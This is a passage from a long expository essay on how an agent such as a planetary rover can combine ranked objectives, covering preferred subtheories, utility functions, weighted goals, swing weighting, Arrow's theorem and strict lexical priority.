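| Number met by rank | {A, C} | {B, C, D} |

Under the operators' own ranking, the crater rim is the highest-ranked task in both {A, C} and {A, D}, and the core is the most important task missing from both, so the best-met and worst-missed rules cannot choose between them. Neither rule can choose between {A, C} and {A} alone, so an agent that strictly followed either one would have no reason to take the photograph without a further instruction, such as to add any objective that still fits.

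Inclusion and counting give the same answer whenever each rank has only one objective. {A, C} and {A, D} both include the rim, so they beat {B, C, D}, which does not. The better of those two is the one that includes the photograph.

When tasks share ranks, comparing sets by counting and by inclusion can give different results. Each of the three sets includes one upper-rank task, but {B, C, D} includes two lower-rank tasks and the others only one, so it wins by counting. Under inclusion, {B, C, D} is incomparable with both other sets, because its upper-rank task is B and theirs is A. The sets {A, C} and {A, D} have the same upper-rank task but different lower-rank tasks, so they are incomparable too.

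### Why unattainable objectives should go first

Suppose the operators leave the far ridge, their top priority, in the list with a rank of 5. No attainable set includes it, so the ridge is always the most important task the rover misses. All 11 attainable sets therefore tie under the worst-missed rule, and staying parked all day ranks as high as any other plan.

The other three rules give the same results with or without the ridge, because no set includes it. But an agent that uses the worst-missed rule, or does not yet know which rule it will use, should first remove every objective it could not achieve even if it pursued nothing else.

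This does not always fix the worst-missed rule. If the rim and the core share the top rank, the rover can achieve either but not both, so every plan misses a top-ranked task and all the sets tie again. The same happens whenever top-ranked objectives conflict, which is when an agent is likely to want help.

### How the rules are related

Brewka proves that if one set is strictly better than another under the best-met rule or the worst-missed rule, it is also strictly better under inclusion. Brewka also proves that a set that is strictly better under inclusion is strictly better by counting, and that a set that is strictly better under either the best-met rule or the worst-missed rule is never worse under the other.

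It follows that no two of these rules rank the same two sets in opposite orders. They differ only in which sets they rank as tied or leave incomparable. A set that wins by counting is therefore unbeaten under the other three rules.

Counting leaves the fewest questions open because it treats objectives of the same rank as interchangeable. That can be a mistake, since people may put two objectives in the same rank only because they have not decided between them. Suppose the operators group the rim with the core for that reason, and the rover follows the counting rule and drills. If the operators later decide that the rim matters more, {A, C} will have been the better choice.

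Inclusion avoids this mistake. If, at the first rank where two sets differ, one set contains all of the other's objectives and more, it will win however the operators later order the objectives within that rank. If each set has an objective the other lacks, some orders favour one set and some favour the other. So one set beats another under inclusion exactly when it would win under every way of breaking the ties.

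The rule comes from work on conflicting beliefs. Brewka (1989), in *Preferred Subtheories*, studied default reasoning, which uses rules of thumb that can contradict each other. For example, "birds fly" and "penguins don't fly" conflict when the bird is a penguin. Brewka sorted such premises into layers by reliability. To form a *preferred subtheory*, a reasoner keeps as much of the most reliable layer as is consistent, then adds as much of the next layer as it can without contradiction, and so on.

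Replacing "consistent" with "attainable" gives a way to choose objectives. With the operators' ranking, the rover keeps the rim (7 units), skips the core (which would bring the total to 11), adds the photograph (for a total of 10) and skips the relay (which would bring the total to 13), so it ends with {A, C}. With shared ranks, it may start with either the rim or the core. Both lower tasks fit after the core, but only one fits after the rim. The three possible results are the three sets that are incomparable under inclusion.

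Benferhat, Cayrol and colleagues later added the counting rule when they refined Brewka's ordering in *Inconsistency management and prioritized syntax-based entailment*. A survey of this work, *Twenty-Five Years of Preferred Subtheories*, finds the same idea reused, and sometimes reinvented, in research on preferences, voting and combining several people's judgements. Van Berkel, D'Agostino and Modgil (2025) adapted it for reasoners with limited resources in *A dialectical formalisation of preferred subtheories reasoning under resource bounds*.

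Several unbeaten sets can be useful information for an agent that works for someone else. *Generating Plans for Qualitative Goal Preferences* points out that two sets may be incomparable in the agent's model only because the agent does not know what the human prefers. In that case, the agent should list the sets that might be best and ask the human, because a set it picked arbitrarily could be one the human dislikes.

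### What "more important" means under each rule

Brewka thinks there is no single best way to read ranks, and so no single best rule. The best-met rule suits objectives that are substitutes. Someone trying to get home may rank a direct train above a bus and a bus above a long walk, and once she has a seat on the train, the bus adds nothing. The worst-missed rule suits requirements whose failures differ in severity, as when an inspector grades a bridge by its most serious defect. Brewka notes that fuzzy constraint satisfaction, an established method for solving problems with conflicting constraints, also judges each solution by its worst violation.

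Inclusion suits an agent that is sure about the order of the ranks but has not compared the objectives within each rank. Counting suits objectives that are interchangeable within a rank, such as rock samples of equal scientific interest.

An agent can use different rules for different parts of a decision. In Brewka's example, a couple choosing a film both rank comedy above action and action above tragedy. They compare genres by the best-met rule, since a film has only one genre. They compare casts by counting their favourite actors, because seeing more of them is more fun, and her favourites take precedence over his because it is her birthday. They care equally about genre and actors, so one film beats another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Two of the six films showing that evening are unbeaten. One is a comedy with two of her favourite actors, and the other is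 an action film with the same two and one of his.

Rewriting the objectives can also make one rule give the same order as another. Brewka shows that the worst-missed rule gives the same order as inclusion applied to a list of combined objectives. For the rover, the list would be "the rim", then "the rim and the core", then "the rim, the core and the photograph", then "all four". Both {A, C} and {A, D} meet only the first of these, so they tie, and {B, C, D} meets none. Joining the tasks with "or" instead of "and" gives the best-met rule. People who disagree about which rule to use may therefore disagree about what the objectives are.

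With the operators' order, all four rules put the crater rim alone above the core, the photograph and the relay together, although the ranking itself does not require this. Operators who think that enough lesser tasks could make up for missing the rim need weights instead of these rules. Weights measure how much more important one task is than another. Whether any objective deserves a priority that lesser ones can never outweigh is a separate question.

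### A ranking needs a rule

Some definitions include a choice of rule, which makes the choice easy to overlook. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice is buying a house and cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, in that order. The entry defines such a list of priorities so that earlier ones always take precedence. By that definition, Alice prefers an affordable but shoddy house in a bad area to a fine house in a good area that is slightly over budget. She may well have that preference, but an estate agent could not infer it from the order of her priorities alone.

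Public bodies face the same choice. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Certifying Priority in Evidence-Based Allocation*, study how housing authorities prioritize applicants by criteria such as disability, homelessness and veteran status. They mention rules that rank applicants by the highest-priority criterion they meet, rules that compare applicants on each criterion in order, and rules that add up points. Suppose an authority ranks the three criteria in the order above. A disabled applicant comes ahead of a homeless veteran under the first two kinds of rule, but may come behind under a points system. A disabled veteran ties with a disabled civilian if only the highest criterion counts, but comes ahead if the authority compares them on each criterion in order.

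A logical result in Chang's *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting* (November 2026) supports treating the rule as a separate input. The paper lists 18 ways to get from preferences between single outcomes to preferences between sets of possible outcomes. Its example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One treatment programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People tend to choose the certain programme when the description is about survivors and the gamble when it is about deaths.

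On Chang's account, people always prefer outcomes with more survivors, but they switch between comparing the programmes by their worst possible outcomes and comparing them by their best. He proves that such a switch cannot be reduced to a change in preferences between single outcomes. The parallel with objectives is not exact, because only one outcome in each of Chang's sets will happen, whereas the rover does every task in the set it chooses. But in both cases, knowing how the single items compare is not enough to know how the sets compare.

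*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), a test of how language models reason about preferences, suggests a cautious standard for an agent that has a ranking but hasn't been told which rule to use. When a task leaves the objective open, the test accepts an action only if it is optimal under every objective the task allows. By this standard, if Brewka's four rules are the only candidates, the rover can go ahead with {A, C}, which is unbeaten under all of them. If the operators might instead be adding up values, no set is sure to pass, because the core and the relay together could be worth more than the rim, so the rover should ask whether they are.

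## When does a ranking amount to a utility function?

To decide whether the core and the data relay together are worth more than the crater rim, the operators can give each task a *weight*, a number for how much the task adds to an outcome's value. Two lists of weights can both agree with the operators' ranking and still lead to different choices. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 for A, B, C and D, the set {A, C} scores 10 and {B, C, D} scores 7, so the rover should drive to the rim. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the scores are 8 and 9, so it should stay and drill.

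If operators give each task a weight that respects the ranking and add up the weights in each combination, they could order the 16 combinations of these tasks in 14 different ways, leaving ties aside. Eight of those orders put {A, C} above {B, C, D}, and the other six put it below. With five ranked tasks, there are 516 such orders.

In the list 8, 4, 2, 1, each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so adding up the weights of the objectives achieved gives the same order as Brewka's inclusion rule.

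### A ranking of outcomes

A *utility function* assigns outcomes numbers that agree with the agent's preferences. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who buys three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges were equally affordable. Any numbers will do, as long as the bundle the shopper prefers gets the higher one. The numbers need not measure any inner sensation.

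A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many outcomes always has a utility function. One such function assigns each outcome the number of outcomes it is at least as good as. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences states that this can fail even for a finite set, but the counterexample it cites, by the economist Gérard Debreu, needs infinitely many outcomes.

A full ranking of the rover's outcomes would amount to a utility function, but the ranking of its tasks does not. Even a full ranking of outcomes would not show how strong the operators' preferences are. If they numbered the 16 combinations from 1 to 16, any other numbers in the same order would represent the ranking equally well.

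### Measuring strength with gambles

To give the size of the numbers a meaning, Frank Ramsey proposed in the 1920s to look at preferences between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern refined the idea in 1944. For the rover, it works like this:

1. Choose a very good outcome and a very bad one, such as doing all four tasks and doing none. Give them utilities of 1 and 0. The battery cannot supply all four tasks, but the operators only have to imagine the outcome.
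2. Take an outcome in between, such as {A, C}. Offer the operators a choice between having it for certain and a gamble that yields all four tasks with probability *p* and none otherwise.
3. Adjust *p* until they are indifferent. That probability is the utility of {A, C}.

Operators whose weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1 would be indifferent at 10/15 (about 0.67) for {A, C} and 7/15 (about 0.47) for {B, C, D}. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the figures would be about 0.57 and 0.64.

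An agent can use the same numbers to choose between more complicated gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a lottery that pays $100 with probability 0.5, $300 with probability 0.3 and $200 with probability 0.2. Suppose the agent is indifferent between $200 for certain and a 60% chance of $300 with $100 otherwise. Replacing the $200 prize with that gamble gives a 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.42 chance of $300, with $100 otherwise. The lottery's *expected utility*, the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is therefore 0.42. The agent can compare any two lotteries by reducing each to a single chance of the better prize.

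Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this works for every agent whose preferences meet four conditions. Preferences between gambles must be complete and transitive, like those between sure outcomes. The other two conditions are:

- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a given chance of X, with Z otherwise, is better than the same chance of Y, with Z otherwise.

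An agent that gives one objective strict priority can violate continuity, because it may refuse any risk to that objective, however small.

Utilities measured in this way are on an *interval scale*, like temperatures in Celsius. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, but the ratios between differences are not. Operators with the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 gain 0.7 times as much from moving from nothing to {B, C, D} as from moving from nothing to {A, C}, whichever outcomes they chose for the ends of the scale.

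These utilities reflect the operators' feelings about risk as well as how much they value each result. If the operators dread a mission that achieves nothing, they will demand a high probability before they accept the gamble, which gives both sure sets a high utility. *Expected utility* (2002) recounts that the statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing this kind of utility with the older notion of utility without risk. The economist Kenneth Arrow had already dismissed measured utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". The numbers are still right for choosing between risky plans, because the operators' dread is a valid reason to prefer one plan to another.

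If every plan is certain to work, the operators don't need the gambles, because they can say directly which of the two sets of tasks they prefer. Numerical utilities become useful when plans can fail, or when there are too many sets to compare one by one and the operators would rather judge the tasks separately and add up the results.

### When weights can simply be added

Adding up weights assumes that each task contributes the same amount whatever else the rover does. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the standard conditions for this in their 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

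For choices without risk, the main condition is *preferential independence*. A group of objectives is preferentially independent if the agent's preferences between results for that group do not depend on how the other objectives turn out. For example, if the operators prefer the rim to the core and the relay when the rover has the photograph, they must also prefer it when the rover doesn't. If the condition holds for every group, at least three objectives matter, and each comes in fine enough degrees, the agent's preferences can be represented by a sum with one term for each objective.

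When each objective is either met or not met, and there are at most four of them, independence is enough to guarantee that some weights produce the agent's ranking of sets of objectives. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg showed in 1959 that with five objectives, a ranking can satisfy independence even though no weights produce it.

Gambles require more. A group of objectives is *utility independent* of the rest if preferences between gambles on that group do not depend on how the rest turn out. If this holds for every group, Keeney and Raiffa show that the utility function has one of two forms. One is a simple sum. The other adds interactions between the objectives, all governed by a single number *k*. For two objectives with weights *w*<sub>1</sub> and *w*<sub>2</sub>, achieving both is then worth

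*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + *k* *w*<sub>1</sub> *w*<sub>2</sub>.

If *k* is positive, the two are worth more together than separately. If it is negative, they partly replace each other, and if it is zero, the weights add.

The operators' choice between two coin-toss gambles can show which case applies. In the first gamble, the rover takes the photograph and relays the data if the coin lands heads, and does neither if it lands tails. In the second, it only takes the photograph on heads and only relays the data on tails. Each task has a 50% chance of being done in both gambles, so operators who add up weights must be indifferent between them. Operators who want to be sure of getting at least one task done will prefer the second gamble, and no list of separate weights fits their preferences.

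### Objectives that are worth something only together

Suppose the photograph is worthless unless the rover relays it, and the rover has nothing else to relay. The rim is worth 8, the core 4, and the photograph and relay together 5. Then {A, C} and {A, D} are each worth 8, and {B, C, D} is worth 9, so the rover should drill.

A program that asked the operators to value each task on its own would get 8, 4, 0 and 0, and would send the rover to the rim. No division of the 5 points between the photograph and the relay would correct this. The task with the larger share would get at least 2.5, so either {A, C} or {A, D} would score at least 10.5 and beat {B, C, D}. The independence condition fails because whether the operators care about the relay depends on whether they have the photograph.

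A simple repair is to weight combinations of objectives as well. A *weighted goal* is a condition paired with a number, and an outcome's utility is the sum of the numbers whose conditions it satisfies. For the rover, the weighted goals would be (A, 8), (B, 4) and (C and D, 5).

*Expressive Power of Weighted Propositional Formulas for Cardinal Preference Modelling* (Chevaleyre, Endriss and Lang, 2006) examines which utility functions can be expressed when only certain kinds of condition may carry weights. *Representing Utility Functions via Weighted Goals* (Uckelman, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2009) extends these results. The main ones are below, with the value of achieving nothing set at zero.

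| Conditions that carry weights | Weights allowed | Utility functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Single objectives | any | those in which each objective adds a fixed amount |
| Objectives joined by "and", at most *k* at a time | any | those in which no interaction involves more than *k* objectives |
| Objectives joined by "and", any number | any | all |
| Objectives joined by "or", any number | any | all |
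| Any mixture of "and" and "or" | positive only | all those in which achieving more is never worse |

The third row holds because one can work out the weights from the utilities. If *u*(Y) is the utility of achieving exactly the objectives in Y, the weight on achieving everything in a set X is

*w*(X) = Σ (−1)<sup>|X| − |Y|</sup> *u*(Y), summed over every set Y contained in X.

For two objectives, the weight is the value of achieving both minus the value of each alone. The photograph and the relay get 5 − 0 − 0 = 5. Two photographs of the same outcrop, worth 3 each but only 4 together, get 4 − 3 − 3 = −2, which corrects for counting the same information twice. For larger sets, the formula subtracts the weights of all the smaller combinations within the set. Each utility function fits only one list of weights on "and" combinations.

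Restricting the weights to positive numbers can rule out even simple preferences. Uckelman and colleagues consider two objectives that are worth 1 together and nothing otherwise. Positive weights on "or" conditions cannot produce this, even if the conditions may include "not". Such a condition is false in only one of the four possible outcomes if it mentions both objectives, and in two if it mentions one. It is therefore true in at least one of the three outcomes that are worth nothing, and a positive weight would give that outcome a positive value.

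Languages that can express the same utility functions may need descriptions of very different lengths. If the operators want a sample from at least one of 20 rocks, they need a single weight on an "or" condition. With only "and" conditions, they would need 1,048,575 weights, which are 1 for single rocks, −1 for pairs, 1 for triples and so on. If they want samples from all 20, they need one weight on an "and" condition, but a huge number of weights with only "or" conditions.

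In practice, an agent would usually assign weights only to single objectives and pairs. For 20 objectives that means at most 210 weights, which is still a lot to ask the operators for. Uckelman and colleagues set aside how to obtain the weights from people and whether people think about their preferences this way.

### Why a weight needs a range

If a task is either done or not done, its weight can only be the value of completing it. When an objective can be met to different degrees, its weight has no definite meaning without a range. For example, "Core length matters twice as much as photo coverage" could compare a centimetre of core with a percentage point of coverage, or it could compare the whole difference between the best and worst results the rover might get on each.

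Decision analysts deal with this by *swing weighting*:

1. Set out the worst and best results under consideration for each objective, and score them 0 and 1.
2. Imagine a plan with the worst result on every objective. Choose the one objective that you would most like to raise from its worst result to its best, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Give every other swing points in proportion to its value, then divide all the points by their total to get the weights.

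Suppose the core could be between 10 and 50 centimetres long, and the photograph could cover between 20% and 80% of the outcrop. The operators give 100 points to the swing from the shortest core to the longest and 50 to the swing from the least coverage to the most, so the weights are 2/3 and 1/3. For simplicity, assume the score rises linearly with both core length and coverage. A plan that drills 30 centimetres and covers 20% scores 0.33. One that drills 15 centimetres and covers 80% scores 0.42, so the second plan is better.

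Now the drill wears down and can reach only 30 centimetres. Both plans are still possible, and the operators want the same things as before. But if the program rescales core length to run from 10 to 30 centimetres and keeps the old weights, the plans score 0.67 and 0.50, and the program ranks the wrong one first because each centimetre counts for twice as much as it should. The swing in core length has halved, so it should get 50 points, and both weights should be 1/2. The scores are then 0.50 and 0.63, which restores the original order.

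A statement of an objective's importance is incomplete unless it specifies the objective's worst and best results. Swing weights also rely on independence, because each weight measures the value of moving one objective from its worst result to its best while all the others stay at their worst.

### Ranking the options on each objective

Swing weighting asks a lot of people, and an agent might hope to manage with less. For each objective it could simply put the options in order, without any numbers, and then combine the orders. Suppose the rover has to choose one of three sites, and the operators rank them like this:

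- Science: gully, dune, plain.
- Safety: dune, plain, gully.
- Speed: plain, gully, dune.

Preferring the site that is better on more objectives can produce a cycle. The gully beats the dune on science and speed, the dune beats the plain on science and safety, and the plain beats the gully on safety and speed. Whichever site the operators pick, another one beats it. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

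Arrow proved that the trouble isn't confined to majority rule. His theorem is about combining the preferences of different people, but the mathematics also applies when objectives take the place of voters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions, which for one agent amount to the following:

- Any orders: the rule works however the agent ranks the options on each objective.
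- Overall order: the result is complete and transitive.
- Unanimity: an option that is better than another on every objective is better overall.
- No dictator: no single objective prevails over all the others in every case.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on how those two compare on each objective.

With three or more options, no rule satisfies all five. Strict priority comes close, but it makes the top objective a dictator.

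Giving points for position avoids the circle but violates the last condition. In an example from the encyclopedia, adapted here to objectives, an agent ranks four options W, X, Y, Z on one objective and X, W, Y, Z on two others. With four points for first place, down to one for last, X gets 11 points and W gets 10. If X then drops to last place on the first objective, it gets only 9 and W overtakes it, even though W was already ahead of X there and their order hasn't changed on any objective. The number of options between two others counts as a measure of how strongly one is preferred, and anyone could change that number by adding bad options to the list.

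People who rank AI models by several tests at once face the same problem. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looks for patterns in the tests that would prevent majority circles. One such pattern is *single-peaked* rankings, where the options can be placed along a line so that each ranking has one top option and falls steadily on either side of it. With an odd number of objectives, majority comparisons of these options never form a circle. The rover's sites do not fit this pattern because each comes last on some objective, so none can go in the middle of the line.

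### Do people choose in circles?

Kenneth May tested this on 62 college students (*Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, 1954). He described three hypothetical marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Ranking the partners on each quality produced the same circular pattern as the rover's sites. The students had to choose between two partners at a time, with the pairs presented on different occasions. Seventeen students, or 27%, chose in a circle.

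All 17 students who chose in a circle did so in the direction that majority rule predicts, whereas chance would have produced about eight. The number of circles alone could be noise, since students who tossed a coin for each answer would have chosen in a circle 25% of the time. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, concluded that utility theory cannot even approximately represent people's preferences in many economic situations. The experiment is weak support for such a broad conclusion, because it was informal, concerned imaginary spouses and did not let students say they were indifferent.

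Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such results. *Risky decision making* argues that earlier evidence of circular preferences was not decisive, because people who make mistakes or switch between several consistent orders can produce the same data. For example, a student might think mainly about wealth on one day and looks on another. More recent tests that allow for noise still find some circular preferences that noise cannot explain.

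May's explanation of the circles matters more to an agent deciding what to do than how common they are. He thought the students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. That rule is easy to follow, but it ignores how large the differences are, so a slight edge on two qualities outweighs an enormous gap on the third.

### Comparing strengths across objectives

Some philosophers doubt that Arrow's theorem applies within one agent. Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that it does not apply to conflicts between moral values. Her reason was that a value such as honesty, unlike a voter who can change their mind, allows only one ranking of a given set of options, so a rule for combining values need not work for every possible combination of rankings.

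This is a fair objection when the options are fixed. However, related theorems need only one combination of orders. They assume instead that the agent must treat two pairs of options alike if both pairs show the same pattern of better and worse on every objective. An agent can reasonably reject that too. The gully may be slightly faster than the dune and far more dangerous, while in another pair of sites, one is far faster than the other and only slightly more dangerous.

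Both the theorem and its relatives exclude information about size, which an agent often has. Morreau, who studies how scientists choose between theories, observes that using only the order of the theories on each criterion is generally unrealistic, since scientists can often measure simplicity and fit to data. The rover's operators can do the same. Suppose they use swing weighting and score the sites as follows:

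| Site | Science | Safety | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gully | 60 | 0 | 5 | 65 |
| Dune | 50 | 30 | 0 | 80 |
| Plain | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The order within each column is the same as before, but the overall ranking no longer forms a circle. The dune comes first because its large advantage in safety outweighs the gully's small advantages in science and speed. No objective is a dictator, and the comparison between any two sites depends only on their own scores, so this method meets the spirit of all five conditions. The theorem doesn't rule it out because the method uses the size of the differences between scores as well as their order.

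The operators need an exchange rate between speed and safety, which the swings supply. Measuring each objective separately would not have been enough. If the operators multiplied every speed score by ten, the differences within that column would keep their proportions, but the totals would become 110, 80 and 120, and the plain would win. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the impossibility remains if people's utilities can be measured but not compared with each other. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that for people, even limited comparisons, such as knowing who is worse off or who gains more from a change, make further rules possible.

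Using the same grades for every objective is a less demanding way to make objectives comparable. The agent could grade each site as good, acceptable or poor on each objective and rank the sites by their median grade. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions rewritten for grades if the number of voters (here, objectives) is odd. But "good" has to mean the same thing for safety as for speed. If the thresholds can differ between objectives in unknown ways, an impossibility result close to Arrow's applies.

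John Harsanyi derived the weighted sum in a different way in 1955. If a society's preferences between gambles satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the society is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi does not identify the weights. If his result were applied to the rover, the operators would still have to decide how much safety is worth in units of science.

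Harsanyi's assumption about indifference is also stronger than it looks when objectives replace people. In the coin toss with the photograph and the relay, each task has the same chance under both gambles, so the gambles are equally good when judged by either task alone. Operators can reasonably prefer the gamble that guarantees them something, but this preference breaks Harsanyi's condition. A utility function can still represent their preferences, but it needs a weight on the combination of the two tasks.

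## Should one objective have strict priority over the rest?

If the operators add up weights, enough lesser tasks can make up for missing the crater rim. Operators who think nothing could make up for missing the rim can give it *strict priority*, which means that no gain in lower objectives justifies any loss in a higher one. They would send the rover to the rim even if staying behind let it complete a thousand other tasks. Philosophers call this *lexical* or *lexicographic* priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same.

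### The case for strict priority

Strict priority needs only a ranking, so the operators don't have to say how many photographs reaching the rim is worth. It also makes an agent easier to predict. Anyone who knows that the rim comes first can tell that the rover will go there if it can, even if lower tasks are added to the list. With weights, a dozen extra photographs might outweigh reaching the rim.

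Philosophers more often defend strict priority because they think some things should not be traded at all. Huemer (2010) collects several examples in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is wrong to knowingly punish someone for a crime they did not commit, whatever the consequences. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing Mozart's music. He feared that without such a view, a large enough gain in lesser goods could justify any loss of quality.

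Martin Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* (2025) discusses a common test case, whether it could be right to take an innocent life to spare a huge number of people a mild headache. Judith Jarvis Thomson thought it "obviously true" that it could not, though Alastair Norcross has argued against the principle. Those who agree with Thomson think it is a mistake even to ask how many headaches equal a life.

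### Scheduling a satellite

Engineers have used strict priority for more practical reasons. *Tractable Goal Selection with Oversubscribed Resources* (Rabideau, Chien and McLaren, 2008) describes a scheduler based on the operation of Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite. The satellite can point its instruments at only one target at a time, and scientists request more observations than it can make. Each request has a fixed start time, an estimate of the resources it needs and a priority.

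The scheduler goes through the requests from highest to lowest priority and accepts each one that does not conflict with those it has already accepted, so no number of lower requests can displace a higher one. This procedure selects {A, C} for the rover under the operators' ranking, as Brewka's method of preferred subtheories does.

Strict priority makes the schedule easy to revise. If the satellite detects an eruption, it can raise the priority of the next image of that volcano. Requests with a higher priority than the changed one stay as they were, so the scheduler has to reconsider only the rest. It also keeps rejected requests in case resources become available later. Once an activity has started, though, the scheduler lets it continue even if something more important comes up.

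According to Rabideau and colleagues, the satellite's scientists were "most comfortable" with this scheme. When requests have equal priority, the scheduler takes the earlier one first, which can waste resources. For example, if the rim and the core shared the top rank and the request for the rim came first, the rover would complete fewer tasks.

To see how much the order of tied requests matters, the researchers compared a prototype with a much slower program that tried every order. In simulations with up to 300 requests, the prototype scored the same or slightly lower. However, their scoring formula does not quite express strict priority. If at most *k* requests share a priority level, a request scores 1 at the top level, 1/*k* at the next, 1/*k*² at the one below, and so on. So *k* requests at the second level score the same as one top request, and adding any request from a lower level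 makes their total higher. Dividing by *k* + 1 at each step instead would fix this. The prototype doesn't use the scores to choose requests, so the error affects only the comparison.

### Priorities that leave some objectives unranked

A robot's designers may be sure that avoiding collisions comes first but have no view on whether saving energy matters more than saving time. They can express this in a *rulebook*, a format that Andrea Censi and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each rule scores a plan by how badly it violates the rule, with zero for full compliance. The designers rank only the pairs of rules they are sure about. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-priority rule.

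Suppose safety ranks above both energy and time, which are unranked against each other. A route with violation scores of 1 for safety, 3 for energy and 4 for time beats one with scores of 2, 4 and 1, because it is safer. But a route with scores of 2, 3 and 4 is incomparable with the one that scores 2, 4 and 1, because they are equally safe and each is better on one of the other two rules.

A planner therefore has to look for all the unbeaten routes, and there can be a great many. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (Muhammetkulyyev, Salzman and Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a faster way to find them. On a road map of the San Francisco Bay Area with four rules, an earlier exact method solved none of the test problems within five minutes, while the new method solved all but three. On the largest random networks with three rules, the new method was more than 100 times faster.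 The researchers did not test it on robots.

The program can save more time by accepting routes that are only approximately as good, within a tolerance such as 1%. Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues let one route replace another if, for every rule on which it is worse by more than the tolerance, there is a higher-priority rule on which it is either better or worse by less than the tolerance. This definition is very lenient towards lower-priority rules. If two routes violate the safety rule equally, the slower one can replace the faster one even if it takes a million times as long. The definition rules this out only when both routes comply fully with the safety rule. The researchers acknowledge that the routes the program returns need not be close to the best. They report run times and numbers of routes, but not how much worse the routes are.

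They also considered a definition that seems more sensible, in which a higher rule excuses a lower one only if the improvement on it exceeds the tolerance. A difference in safety of 0.1% would then not excuse an enormous delay. However, this definition can break a chain of comparisons. Take three routes and a tolerance that lets a violation double:

- Route P has violations of 3, 4 and 2.
- Route Q has violations of 2, 2 and 2.
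- Route R has violations of 4, 1 and 1.

P is within the tolerance of Q on every rule, and Q beats R because Q is safer. But P is not an acceptable substitute for R, because P uses four times as much energy as R and is not twice as safe. A search that dropped R because of Q, and then replaced Q with P, would be left with no acceptable substitute for R.

### Weights that act like strict priority

If every plan is certain to work and every objective is either met or missed, an agent can get the effect of strict priority by using weights such as 8, 4, 2 and 1, where each weight exceeds the sum of those below it. When the agent compares two sets of objectives it could meet, the set that includes the most important objective on which they differ always has the higher total, because all the lower weights combined are less than that objective's weight.

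The condition is also necessary if the weights must order every combination correctly. If B, C and D together weighed at least as much as A, then {B, C, D} would tie with or outrank {A}. The smallest whole-number weights that meet the condition are 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling at each step, so with 20 objectives the top one needs a weight of 524,288.

This method gives poor results when plans can fail. Suppose the rover gets a bigger battery that can power all four tasks, but the slope to the crater rim is icy. If it leaves at noon, it has a 51% chance of reaching the rim but no time for the other three tasks. If it leaves at dawn, it has a 50% chance of reaching the rim and will certainly complete the other three.

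| Plan | Chance of A | B, C and D | Expected total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 51% | not done | 0.51 × 8 = 4.08 |
| Dawn | 50% | certain | 0.50 × 8 + 7 = 11 |

An agent that gives strict priority to reaching the rim first compares its chances of getting there, so it sets out at noon. An agent that weights the objectives instead sets out at dawn, which scores 11 against 4.08 for noon.

The operators could raise the weight of the rim. Anything above 700 would make noon win, because a 1% chance of the rim would then be worth more than 7. But if the chances differed by only 0.1%, they would need more than 7,000. No finite weight is enough for every case:

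1. Let *w* be the weight of the rim and *b* the combined weight of the other three tasks, both above zero. The noon plan reaches the rim with probability *p* + *d*, and the dawn plan with probability *p*.
2. The noon plan scores (*p* + *d*)*w* and the dawn plan scores *pw* + *b*. Noon therefore wins only if *d* is greater than *b*/*w*.
3. However large *w* is, *b*/*w* is still above zero, so *d* can be smaller than that. The weights then favour dawn, while strict priority favours noon.

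Putting weights on combinations of tasks does not help either. If achieving nothing has a utility of zero, the expected utility of the noon plan approaches *p* times the utility of reaching the rim alone as *d* shrinks. The dawn plan has probability *p* of reaching the rim and completing the other three tasks, which is better than reaching the rim alone, and it still completes those three tasks if it fails to reach the rim. Any utility function that agrees with strict priority about sure outcomes will therefore favour the dawn plan once *d* is small enough.

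The proof relies on arbitrarily small differences in probability. An agent that rounds every probability to a whole percent can use weights of 1,030,301, 10,201, 101 and 1, and will always make the choice that strict priority requires. A 1% chance of the rim is worth 10,303.01, just above the 10,303 that the other three tasks are worth together.

### Priority over continuous quantities

When objectives come in degrees, there may be no suitable utility function even without risk. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the standard proof in 1954. Suppose the rover can drill a core of any length from 10 to 50 centimetres and photograph between 20% and 80% of an outcrop. The operators always prefer a longer core, and coverage matters only when two cores are exactly the same length. The proof shows that no assignment of single numbers can represent these preferences:

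1. Suppose some utility function did represent them. For any core length, 80% coverage has a higher utility than 20%, so there is a gap between the two utilities. Choose a fraction, a ratio of two whole numbers, that lies inside the gap.
2. A longer core with 20% coverage beats a shorter one with 80%. The gap for the longer core therefore lies entirely above the gap for the shorter one, and every length has a different fraction.
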